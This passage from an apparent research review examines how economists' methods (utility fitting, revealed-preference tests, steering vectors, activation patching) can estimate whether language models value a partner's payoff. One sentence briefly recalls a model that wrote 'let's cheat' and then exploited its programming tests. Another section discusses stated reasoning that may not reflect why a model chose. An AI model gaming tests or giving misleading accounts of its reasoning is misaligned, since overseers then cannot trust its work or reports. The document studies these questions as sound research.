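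| Points the recipient gained per point given up (m) | Average share of tokens passed |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 9% |
| 1/3 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 21% |
| 1 | 17–24% |
| 2 | 30–32% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 37% |

On average, people gave more when each token they gave earned the recipient more, but individuals differed widely. About 23 per cent of the students kept everything, 6 per cent gave every token to whichever player got more points for it, as a joint-welfare agent would, and 14 per cent always equalised the payoffs. An equaliser passes three-quarters of the tokens at m = 1/3 but only a quarter at m = 3, whereas a welfare weight predicts passing more as m rises.

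Andreoni and Miller also tested whether each person's choices were consistent with any stable preference. Suppose a player has 40 tokens, each worth 3 points to the player or 1 to the recipient, and passes 35. The player gets 15 points and the recipient gets 35. The two values are then swapped, and the player passes 5 tokens, so the player gets 35 points and the recipient gets 15. In each game, the player could have chosen the other game's allocation and had tokens left over. If the player prefers more points to fewer, no stable preference can explain both choices.

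The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several choices. Only 18 of the 176 students violated it or one of two related axioms, and only 3 did so by more than a small margin. The test was demanding, since 78 per cent of simulated players choosing at random failed it when given eight choices, and 95 per cent when given eleven.

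However, consistent choices do not show that an agent considers payoffs. An agent that always passes half its tokens, whatever they are worth, satisfies GARP because its choices maximise the product of the two payoffs. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this habit either. An experimenter could test for it by giving the recipient many points before the game starts. An agent that maximised the product would then pass fewer tokens, while one following the habit would still pass half.

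Predicting new behaviour is a harder test of a utility function. Andreoni and Miller fitted utility functions to the students' choices, using the same formula that Wei and colleagues later used as a training reward. They then used the fitted functions to predict the cooperation rate in their own 1993 experiment, which had 200 single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The prediction was between 6 and 22 per cent, and the actual rate was 20 per cent.

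### Allowing for noisy choices

Real choices rarely switch cleanly at one value of m. Researchers therefore assume that an agent is more likely to choose an option the more it prefers it, and estimate the amount of noise along with the preference. For the simple gift, a common formula is

probability of giving = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wm − 1)/λ)),

where λ is the noise. As λ approaches zero, the agent always picks the option it prefers. As λ grows, its choices approach a coin toss. The estimation procedure searches for the w and λ that make the observed choices most probable.

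At m = 1, an altruist with w = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 gives 27 per cent of the time, and so does a selfish agent with λ = 1. At m = 4, the altruist gives 88 per cent of the time, while the selfish agent still gives 27 per cent of the time. A single giving rate is therefore weak evidence about w, and how giving changes with m is much stronger evidence.

### A utility function for GPT-4o

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, applied this method to a language model before and after training. They assumed the utility function

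u = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner used the same strategy − α × shortfall − β × lead.

All four quantities are averages over what the agent expects to happen. The shortfall is how far the agent's payoff is below its partner's, and the lead is how far it is above. The weights α and β are the envy and guilt terms from the second section. The new term, κ, represents a Kantian morality in which an agent considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

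The function has no separate weight for joint welfare, but it includes joint welfare as a special case. With α = −0.5, β = 0.5 and κ = 0, u equals half the total payoff, whichever player is ahead. If a model trained on joint-welfare reward had learned to value the total payoff, an ideal estimate would give these values.

The researchers used three games, with six sets of payoffs for each. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In the trust game, the first player can invest, and the second either shares the proceeds or keeps most of them. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get only 10 points if the second rejects it. The researchers asked the model to say what it would do in each role and to estimate how often other players would cooperate. They repeated each scenario 50 times,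 and the model had no memory of its earlier answers.

GPT-4o's choices show why one welfare weight is not enough. In one version of the dilemma, both players get 45 points if they cooperate and 15 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10. After its partner cooperated, GPT-4o cooperated 90 per cent of the time, giving up 45 points so that the partner gained 35, which requires a weight of at least about 1.3. After its partner defected, it defected 98 per cent of the time rather than give up 5 points for the partner to gain 75, which implies a weight below 0.07.

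Guilt without envy can explain both choices, and the fitted values were β = 0.61 for guilt and α = 0.04 for envy. A habit of copying the partner's move explains the choices equally well, because in this game a partner who has defected never ends up with the lower payoff.

The result also depended on the wording of the instructions. GPT-4o cooperated after a defection 95 per cent of the time with the instructions that an earlier study had given to human participants, and 2 per cent of the time with the researchers' adapted version. The model's behaviour reversed on this measure, although Lu and colleagues describe the two sets of results as qualitatively similar.

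### Training a "rational" and a "moral" agent

The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to be selfish and another to give equal weight to self-interest and Kantian morality. Each copy learned from 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, produced as follows:

1. A program drew four payoffs between 0 and 100 that formed a prisoner's dilemma.
2. It assumed that other players cooperate as often as people did in the earlier study: 33 per cent of the time when moving first, 28 per cent after cooperation and 11 per cent after defection.
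3. It calculated the strategy that maximised the target utility function, with κ = 0 for the rational agent and κ = 0.5 for the moral one. Both had α = β = 0.
4. It wrote out the calculation and the answer as the response for the model to imitate.

In four-fifths of the examples, the researchers kept only payoffs where the target strategy differed from that of an altruist or other rival type, so a different preference could not explain the same answers.

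The table shows how often each agent made the more cooperative choice, averaged over the six sets of payoffs. The human figures come from the earlier study, which had 112 participants.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
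| Invests in the trust game | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Shares the proceeds | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposes an equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

In the dilemma, the rational agent learned to defect when moving second, as a selfish player should. It was much less selfish in the other two games. It shared the proceeds of the trust game more than half the time, although keeping them always earned it more. It also rejected every 15-point offer in the ultimatum game, even though rejection left it with 10. The moral agent should have accepted every offer too, because accepting is better for itself and better as a rule for everyone.

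OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini came closer to the selfish ideal without this training. They almost never cooperated, and they accepted every unequal split.

The best evidence that training taught more than a fixed answer comes from the dilemma where mutual cooperation pays each player 45. The total is 90 if both cooperate but 100 if only one does, so the target utility function favours defecting on the first move, defecting after cooperation and cooperating after defection. A version of the moral agent without cues about its identity always followed this pattern, and it almost always cooperated when the payoffs made mutual cooperation better. The main version responded less clearly, cooperating on the first move 90 per cent of the time.

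### Intended and estimated values

Because a known utility function generated the training data, Lu and colleagues could compare the estimates with the values they had intended.

| Parameter | GPT-4o, estimated | Rational agent, intended | Rational agent, estimated | Moral agent, intended | Moral agent, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy, α | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt, β | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
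| Kantian morality, κ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Noise, λ | 1.77 | – | 4.53 | – | 2.41 |

The moral agent's κ rose most of the way to its target, and guilt fell in both agents. But both kept a sizeable guilt term, more than 20 standard errors from zero, that was not in their training data. Leaving κ aside, a guilt term of β acts like a welfare weight of β/(1 − β) when the agent is ahead. By that measure, the moral agent valued its partner's points about 0.8 times as much as its own, although its training examples gave them no weight.

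Training may have left part of GPT-4o's original guilt in place, or the estimates may be distorted. Fitting the same function to simulated players who follow a known preference exactly would help distinguish these two explanations.

The rational agent's κ moved away from its target. Lu and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The more plausible is that the training set was too small or narrow. The other is that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to behave as it does, because the first two terms of the utility function are then nearly equal. This doesn't fit the rational agent well, because it always cooperated when moving first and never when moving second, yet expected others to cooperate about half the time in either role.

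### Actions that contradict stated beliefs

In the dilemma with 45 points for mutual cooperation, the rational agent reported a 50 per cent chance that its partner would cooperate if the agent cooperated first, and a 47 per cent chance if it defected first. The agent always cooperated first, even though under these beliefs cooperating is worth 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50.

The beliefs in its training data don't justify this either, since under them a selfish player should cooperate first in only one of the six sets of payoffs. The likely cause, according to Lu and colleagues, is that cooperating first was the best answer in many training examples. The agent seems to have learned it as a habit.

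Because the fit has no term for such a habit, the habit can show up in the estimates as a moral preference. If both players cooperate first and defect second, they average 50 points, compared with 15 if both always defect, so a positive κ favours the agent's strategy. Guilt favours it too, because defecting first would often leave the agent 80 points ahead. At the estimated values of α, β and κ, cooperating first is slightly better than defecting.

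The test format may have made the mismatches worse, because the training examples contained full calculations but the tests limited each answer to 20 characters, too few for a calculation. The researchers treat the parameters as a compact summary of behaviour and do not claim to have recovered the model's real preferences.

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents as sellers who repeatedly set prices against a copy of themselves. With a prompt that emphasised long-run profit, GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, the rational agent 1.73 and the moral agent 1.64. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. They see the moral agent's restraint as consistent with Kantian preferences, but their utility function implies a higher price, because a seller who picks the price that would be best if both sellers charged it would choose the monopoly price. Training may instead have given the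 model a general idea of moral conduct that includes fairness to customers.

### What reinforcement learning would add

The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers. These answers stated the reasoning for each choice, so the study shows how well a model can copy a preference already written into its examples, but not whether training on a reward would have produced that preference.

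In a reinforcement-learning version, the researchers could train one copy of a model on its own payoff and another on the sum of both payoffs, then estimate α and β for each and check whether the joint-welfare copy's estimates move towards −0.5 and 0.5. They would also need to measure beliefs before and after training, because a model that trains with cooperative partners may simply come to expect cooperation.

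### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. This set is always large. It includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy equally good, and any positive multiple of a reward that already fits.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, examines how much of this ambiguity remains with different kinds of data. Potential-based bonuses, described in the second section, are one source of it. They don't change the optimal policy, so optimal behaviour cannot reveal whether an agent's reward includes them.

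An agent that always cooperates when the example game is played for one round could have a welfare weight of 0.4, 1 or 10. In a repeated game, a patient agent may cooperate with a smaller weight or none, as the first section shows.

Varying the payoffs rules out many of these candidate rewards. For example, an agent that refuses to give up 1 point so that another agent gains 0.5 can't be giving the other's payoff a weight of 10. But the tests can't distinguish between rewards that imply the same choice in every game, so the result is a range of possible preferences whose width depends on the games used.

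### Beliefs that look like preferences

Suppose a selfish player moves first in a sequential dilemma where both players get 65 points if they cooperate and 25 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator gets 10. The player is sure that the partner will answer defection with defection, so defecting is worth 25 points. Cooperating is worth more if the partner is more than 27 per cent likely to cooperate in return. A player who believes the chance is 60 per cent will therefore cooperate purely out of self-interest.

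If a researcher wrongly assumes that this player expects no cooperation in return, the player will appear to give up 15 points so that the partner gains 65. The researcher will then infer a welfare weight of at least 0.23, which comes entirely from the mistake about the player's beliefs.

The ultimatum game has the same problem. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model's average offer to estimate its guilt parameter. But a selfish proposer who expects the other player to reject anything below 40 per cent will offer 40 per cent, so it will appear to be motivated by guilt.

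Asking players for their beliefs can correct this. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) had people choose in both roles and state what they expected others to do, then used their estimated preferences to predict their choices in dictator and ultimatum games. In the example above, a player who reports a 60 per cent chance of reciprocity gives no evidence of altruism by cooperating first. The player's choice when moving second is more informative because it doesn't depend on a guess about what the partner will do. Returning cooperation means giving up 25 points so that the partner gains 55, which requires a weight of at least 0.45 on the partner's payoff.

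An agent's stated beliefs help only if it acts on them, and the rational agent trained by Lu and colleagues did not. An experimenter can instead tell a language model what rule its partner follows, change that rule, and check that the model's choices change too.

### Different weights in allocation tasks and games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used announced rules of this kind. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games about contributing to a public good, preventing a shared loss and managing a shared resource. Each game had 500 scenarios with different payoffs, lengths and partners. The models also completed 15 sets of choices with no strategic element, including dictator-style allocations and the SVO measure.

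The researchers estimated how much each model valued its own payoff, its partner's payoff, equality and the environment. They also estimated several ways its choices might depart from those values, such as short-sighted planning, repeating the last action and choosing at random. A model might contribute little because it is indifferent to its partner or because it fails to look ahead. When the values and the departures are estimated together, the results include the uncertainty about which explanation is right.

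Without any instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in the allocation tasks (w ≈ 1). In all three games, however, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The difference also appeared in the last round, where the models earned more for themselves than their allocation choices predicted. Planning for later rounds can't explain that result, and beliefs about the partner are an unlikely cause because the prompt stated how the partner would behave.

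The method does detect large differences in preference. In the games, the estimated share of weight on the partner's payoff averaged 0.05 when the researchers told models to care only about their own material payoff, and 0.93 when they told models to care only about their partner's. But these models were following an instruction, and a preference acquired in training may be less clear-cut.

Abels and colleagues found that a model of behaviour fitted to one game had some power to predict behaviour in the others, whereas allocation choices did not consistently predict play. A researcher studying joint-welfare reward should therefore estimate the weight an agent gives to others' payoffs in several games not used in training and in allocation tasks, and compare both sets of estimates with those from the untrained model.

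## Looking inside the model, and whether choices alone can settle the question

An agent's choices are always consistent with more than one preference (see the previous section). With a language model, researchers can also examine the computation behind a choice and change it while the model runs. Whether this could establish that a motive has changed depends on what a motive is, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

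### Three views of what a motive is

On the behaviourist view, a preference is a pattern of choice across circumstances. Saying that an agent values its partner's payoff is shorthand for many facts about its choices, for example that it gives up 1 point when the partner gains 3 but not when the partner gains nothing. A behaviourist would accept that training had changed an agent's motive if the whole pattern had changed, including in last rounds, in games with strangers and in tasks unlike the training game.

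Franz Dietrich and Christian List have defended a mentalist view in economics, on which a preference is an inner state that explains an agent's pattern of choices. The choices are evidence of that state but don't constitute it. Dietrich and List compare preferences to electrons, which physicists take to be real although nobody observes them directly. A mentalist would want evidence that training had changed a state inside the agent and that this state now produces the cooperation.

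Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a third view in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as playing a character suggested by its training text and the conversation. On this view, a generous answer expresses the character's preference, and the model has none of its own. Joint-welfare training could change which character the model plays by default, or how firmly it stays in that character, but would not give the model itself a motive.

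Suppose an agent has memorised an answer to every game it will ever play, and each answer maximises the total payoff. A behaviourist would say the agent prefers joint welfare, but a mentalist would disagree because nothing inside it weighs the partner's payoff. Only examining the agent's internal workings could support the mentalist's verdict.

### Features behind generous and selfish answers

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* is the most detailed attempt to trace a model's giving to its internal workings. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to divide $100 with another player and answer with a single number. They then averaged its most probable answers, weighted by their probabilities. They used two versions of the prompt, identical except that one called the model a "generous" decision maker and the other a "selfish" one.

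| Description in the prompt | Average share given |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4% |
| Generous | 49.1% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |

"Generous" added less than 3 percentage points, while "selfish" removed more than 24, so the contrast between the two prompts comes mostly from the word "selfish".

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find what differed inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. After each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a long list of numbers called its activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because the model spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a very large set. A feature often has a recognisable meaning. For example, one might be active when the text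 is about equal shares. The sum is approximate, so some information is lost.

The researchers then selected features in four steps:

1. They recorded the activation of the prompt's last token under both descriptions and calculated the difference at each layer.
2. They measured how strongly each feature's direction lined up with that difference.
3. They repeated this with eight variations of the prompt, such as a different sum of money or the words "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept a feature only if it was active in every pair of prompts and always pointed the same way.
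4. They ranked the remaining features by the average strength of their alignment and kept the top 2,048, or 0.024 per cent of the total.

The logit lens, which converts a feature's direction into the words that the feature makes more likely, gave clues to what the features meant. Some features promoted words like "zero" and "nothing", some promoted "split", "half" and "equal", and others promoted emotional words such as "sorry" and "reluctant".

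### Swapping features between two runs

A feature that differs between the two prompts might not influence the answer. Activation patching tests for influence by copying part of the model's internal state from one run into another. The researchers ran the model on the generous prompt but overwrote the selected features with the values recorded on the selfish prompt, leaving everything else in the model unchanged.

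Average giving fell from 49.1 to 30.5 per cent, about 69 per cent of the way to the selfish result. The researchers also replaced smaller groups of features. They had labelled some of the 2,048 features System 1 if they were more active on questions that need a quick judgement, or System 2 if they were more active on questions that need several steps of reasoning. The labels come from psychology, but here they only describe which test questions activate a feature.

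| Features replaced | Fall in average giving, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 18.6 |
| The 655 System 1 and System 2 features | 18.8 |
| The 328 System 2 features | 10.3 |
| The 327 System 1 features | 1.0 |
| 327 unclassified features, chosen at random | 0.5 |

When the researchers replaced the System 1 and System 2 features together, giving fell by 18.8 points. When they replaced each group separately, the two reductions added up to only 11.3 points. The groups' effects therefore depend on each other, and testing one group at a time would underestimate their combined effect.

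In another comparison, replacing the features that promoted words like "zero" and "half" changed the allocations substantially, while replacing the emotional features had almost no effect. The number-word features may be part of how the model works out a fair division, or they may only influence which number it outputs. A feature that makes "50" a more likely output will raise giving in this game even if it has nothing to do with the other player.

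### Adding a generous direction

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researchers here built one from how the 655 classified features differed between the generous and selfish prompts. They multiplied it by a number α and added it while the model answered a prompt that did not describe its character. Positive values of α concentrated the answers on an equal split, and negative values moved them towards zero.

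The researchers then applied the same vector to four other settings: a dictator game in which gifts shrink or grow, an ultimatum game, a public goods game and a trust game. In the trust game, the model could send part of $100 to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. The model sent 16.4 per cent without steering, 43.2 per cent with α = 1 and 2.8 per cent with α = −1. Offers and contributions in the other games moved in the same directions.

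Higher investment in the trust game could come from a change in expectations rather than motive. A selfish investor who expects to get back more than a third of the tripled amount should send everything. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built one steering vector for a model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from others. The second had more influence on the model's predictions about other players, so the two are at least partly separate. The vector built from the words "generous" and "selfish" could contain some of both.

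Expectations matter less in the public goods game. Each dollar contributed pays 50 cents to each of four players, so the contributor loses 50 cents and the other three gain $1.50 between them, whatever they contribute. In a single round, contributing requires a welfare weight of at least 1/3.

As a placebo test, the researchers steered the model on three puzzles with whole-number answers, such as how much a ball costs if a bat costs $10 more and the two cost $12 together. The answers barely changed, so the vector doesn't simply raise or lower every number the model writes. However, steering may have less effect on these puzzles because each has one correct answer, while there is no single correct way to divide $100.

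Two other tasks in the study provide a closer comparison. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe and a risky investment, and in the other, between today and a year from now. Neither choice affected anyone else. The researchers connect their results with evidence that people's preferences in different economic domains are correlated. They would need that explanation only if steering had changed these choices too. If it did, at least part of the vector's effect had nothing to do with other people.

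### Generosity or joint welfare

The dictator game with different multipliers helps test whether the vector encodes concern for joint welfare, because giving lowers the total when the recipient gets only 25 cents for each dollar given.

The table compares an agent that maximises the total with one that wants equal payoffs and one that always answers "half".

| What the agent does | Gift when $1 becomes 25 cents | Gift when $1 becomes $1 | Gift when $1 becomes $4 |
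|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | $0 | Any amount | $100 |
| Equalises the payoffs | $80 | $50 | $20 |
| Always answers "half" | $50 | $50 | $50 |

Positive steering made choices more generous in every game, including the one where a dollar given away becomes 25 cents. This fits a disposition to give or to share equally, but not a preference for joint welfare.

This is unsurprising, because the researchers obtained the vector by telling the model to be generous or selfish, and a generous character gives even when the gift is inefficient. They never trained the model on a reward for the total payoff, so joint-welfare training might change different features. Their features are still a reasonable place to start looking for its effects.

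The features also depend on the model. In Sun and Zhang's experiments, Qwen 2.5-7B gave away only $15 of $100 without steering, while Llama gave away about $46. Steering Qwen towards altruism raised its offer to $55, but steering it away from altruism had weak effects and, at high strength, increased some offers. They suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. Qwen may also have had little room to lower its offers, just as Llama had little room to raise its own.

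### A cooperation direction that depends on two words

Researchers usually name an internal direction after the behaviour it produces, so the name can be wrong for the same reasons as an interpretation of the behaviour. For example, *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studies the prisoner's dilemma in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with options named "Cooperate" and "Defect".

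The researchers applied the logit lens to the model's whole activation after each layer. For the first three-quarters of the layers, the model leaned towards "Defect". The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 0.95 near the end, before the last layer reduced it to 0.39. They also found a single direction that controlled the choice. Fixing its value at one position in one layer could move the model from certain defection to near-certain cooperation while its writing remained fluent.

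This direction would pass many tests for an internal preference to cooperate. It has a strong causal effect, and it still worked when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs. But it stopped working when they replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels, so they conclude that the words trigger the behaviour.

They also tested four models on 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. No model cooperated consistently in any of the dilemmas, and none was good at finding the selfish solution either. Qwen2.5-72B did best, coming close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of the games, while Llama-3-70B did so in none. The models may therefore have made poor use of the payoffs in general, so these games provide little evidence about their concern for a partner.

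The researchers found the direction by looking inside the model, but they had to change the labels to find out what it did. A causal test of the *altruism* features is limited in the same way, because it can show that they influence giving but not that they represent the recipient's welfare.

### Steering with emotions

How much a model gives can also change without any direct appeal to altruism. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) steered six models towards anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness in the dictator and ultimatum games. They trained small changes to the matrices that control attention, rather than adding a fixed vector. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, and the effect of these changes depends on the surrounding text.

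They ran 200 games for each of the 15 combinations of five emotions and three roles (dictator, ultimatum proposer and ultimatum responder). A combination scored 2 points if the model's behaviour shifted the way people's does under that emotion, 1 if the shift was ambiguous and 0 if it went the other way.

| Model | Earlier reference method | MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 20 |
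| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 17 |

The highest possible score is 30, but a model whose behaviour shifted up or down at random would average 15. About 70 per cent of such models would score between 12 and 18, so only the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B stand out, and neither is far above chance. MetaSteer beat the reference method on five of the six models, but the scores are weak evidence that it reproduces human emotional responses.

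Jafari and colleagues also compared their changes with ordinary steering vectors for 150 concepts. The two agreed best on broad changes, such as switching to another language, and less well on concepts whose effects depend on context, such as how to frame an argument. The effects of a preference for joint welfare also depend on context, since it should make a model give when each dollar given becomes $4 and keep its money when each becomes 25 cents. A vector that pushes towards giving in both cases cannot reproduce that preference, so the absence of a single "joint welfare" direction would not prove that a model lacks the preference.

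### Stated reasons

Asking a model why it cooperated is much easier than examining its activations. In Sun and Zhang's experiments, steering changed the model's explanations as well as its choices. In the dictator game, the model used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer when steered strongly away from altruism, compared with 0.02 times when steered equally strongly towards altruism.

In other cases, steering changed the model's explanations and choices by different amounts, or in opposite directions. In a game about compensating someone for a loss, it roughly tripled the altruism rating that GPT-4.1-mini gave the model's answers, but raised the amount the model offered by only half. In a trust game after a betrayal, a forgiveness vector made the model write more about restoring confidence but send less money, around $30, as a cautious first step. GPT-4.1-mini rated these answers highly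 forgiving. A researcher who scored only the explanations would have concluded that steering had made the model more forgiving, even though its choices had become less forgiving.

Reasoning that a model writes before it chooses, known as chain of thought, is more plausible as evidence because it can affect the choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared models' direct answers with the same models' answers after reasoning. The scores below measure distance from mutual defection in a 50-round prisoner's dilemma, from 0 if both players always defected to 2 if both always cooperated.

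| Model | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.00 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.00 | 0.29 |

Llama-3-70B cooperated in every round when it answered without reasoning, and almost never when it reasoned first. A behaviourist could include both facts in one long description of the model's preferences. A mentalist would have to explain how a stable concern for the partner disappears when the model reasons. The difference is easier to explain as cue-following, in which the word "Cooperate" prompts a quick answer and reasoning about the payoffs overrides it.

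Even when a model's reasoning changes its choice, what the model writes may not describe the cause of that choice. The "rational" agent that Lu and colleagues trained always cooperated first, although defection was more profitable given its stated beliefs. By contrast, the model that wrote "let's cheat" before exploiting its programming tests did what it had written.

Training on a joint-welfare reward creates a further problem, because when a round goes well, the algorithm described in the third section reinforces everything the agent wrote in it, including its reasoning. If a model writes about fairness before a cooperative move that earns a high reward, training makes both more likely, even if the remark didn't affect the decision. A trained model that talks more about its partner's welfare may just have learned which remarks tend to come before high rewards.

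An experimenter can test a model's stated reasons by editing them. Suppose a model writes that mutual cooperation earns 6 points in total and mutual defection earns 2, then cooperates. The experimenter could swap the two totals in this reasoning and let the model continue. If it now defects, its choice depends on the totals in its reasoning. If it still cooperates, the stated calculation was probably not the reason. Repeating the test with the model's own payoffs would help distinguish concern for the total from self-interest.

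### Tracking features through training

A direct test of whether joint-welfare training changed a model's motive would compare the model's features before and after training, then check whether suppressing the changed features removes the cooperation. No published study appears to have done this, but research on other rewards provides parts of the method.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder on activations from the original model and all the later versions, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. If they had trained a separate autoencoder for each version, feature 500 in one would have had no connection with feature 500 in another.

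The researchers used this method on a small Qwen model that was learning to solve mathematics problems. Most of the change occurred in about ten features, which mainly concerned the layout of answers, such as breaks between steps. Adding these features to the original model raised its score from 0.050 to 0.192, about the same as the 0.175 it reached through training. The score counted an answer only if it was correct and in the required format. When the researchers ignored the format, accuracy changed much less.

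Joint-welfare training could have similar effects. The model that Tennant and colleagues trained could rarely give a legal answer at first, so its largest internal changes might have come from learning to write an action name. Comparing it with a copy rewarded only for its own payoff would separate those changes from the effects of rewarding the players' combined payoff.

Du and colleagues also found features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the improvement. Similarly, researchers might be able to switch off a learned social preference by suppressing certain features but not create it in an untrained model by adding them.

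*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest study in a social setting. It followed a large Qwen model as it learned Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayal, with a reward mostly for the model's own territory. The researchers found features by running the transcripts through a different model, from Google's Gemma family. The features therefore describe what the players wrote, such as offers to divide the map into "your area" and "my area", rather than what happened inside the Qwen model during training. They could show that an agent had begun to use more cooperative language, but not whether it had begun to value its allies' success.

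### The missing experiment

An experiment on joint-welfare reward could combine these methods as follows:

1. Train one copy of a model on the sum of the payoffs and another on its own payoff, with shuffled action names, varied payoffs and some partners that make cooperation pay for a selfish player.
2. Train one autoencoder on activations from the original model and both copies.
3. Find features that respond to the partner's payoff and that grew only in the copy trained on the sum. Also check whether the features from the generous and selfish prompts changed.
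4. While that copy plays games it has not seen before, reset these features to the values they have in the original model on the same prompt.
5. Reset an equal number of randomly chosen features for comparison, and test whether the model can still read a payoff table.

The fourth step resets the features instead of pushing the model in a selfish direction. A strong enough push could make any agent defect, including one that had cooperated for strategic reasons, so the defection would be weak evidence about why the agent had cooperated.

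Patching could also test directly whether the partner's payoff matters. The researchers could run a dictator game in which each dollar given becomes $4 for the recipient, then replace the values of the features that represent this multiplier with those from a game in which each dollar becomes 25 cents. An agent that cares about the total should then stop giving, while one with a habit of generosity should continue.

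Suppose resetting the features removes the cooperation, resetting random features does not, and the patched agent stops giving when the gift would lower the total. A mentalist would have good evidence of an inner state that responds to the partner's payoff and drives the choice. A behaviourist would value the result as a way to predict untested choices. Someone who holds the role-play view could reply that training had made a welfare-maximising character the default, and would want to know whether the same features still guide the model when a prompt gives it a selfish role.

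If cooperation continued after the reset, the result would be harder to interpret. The agent might be following a habit that never involved the partner's payoff, or its concern for the partner could lie in the part of each activation that the autoencoder doesn't capture.
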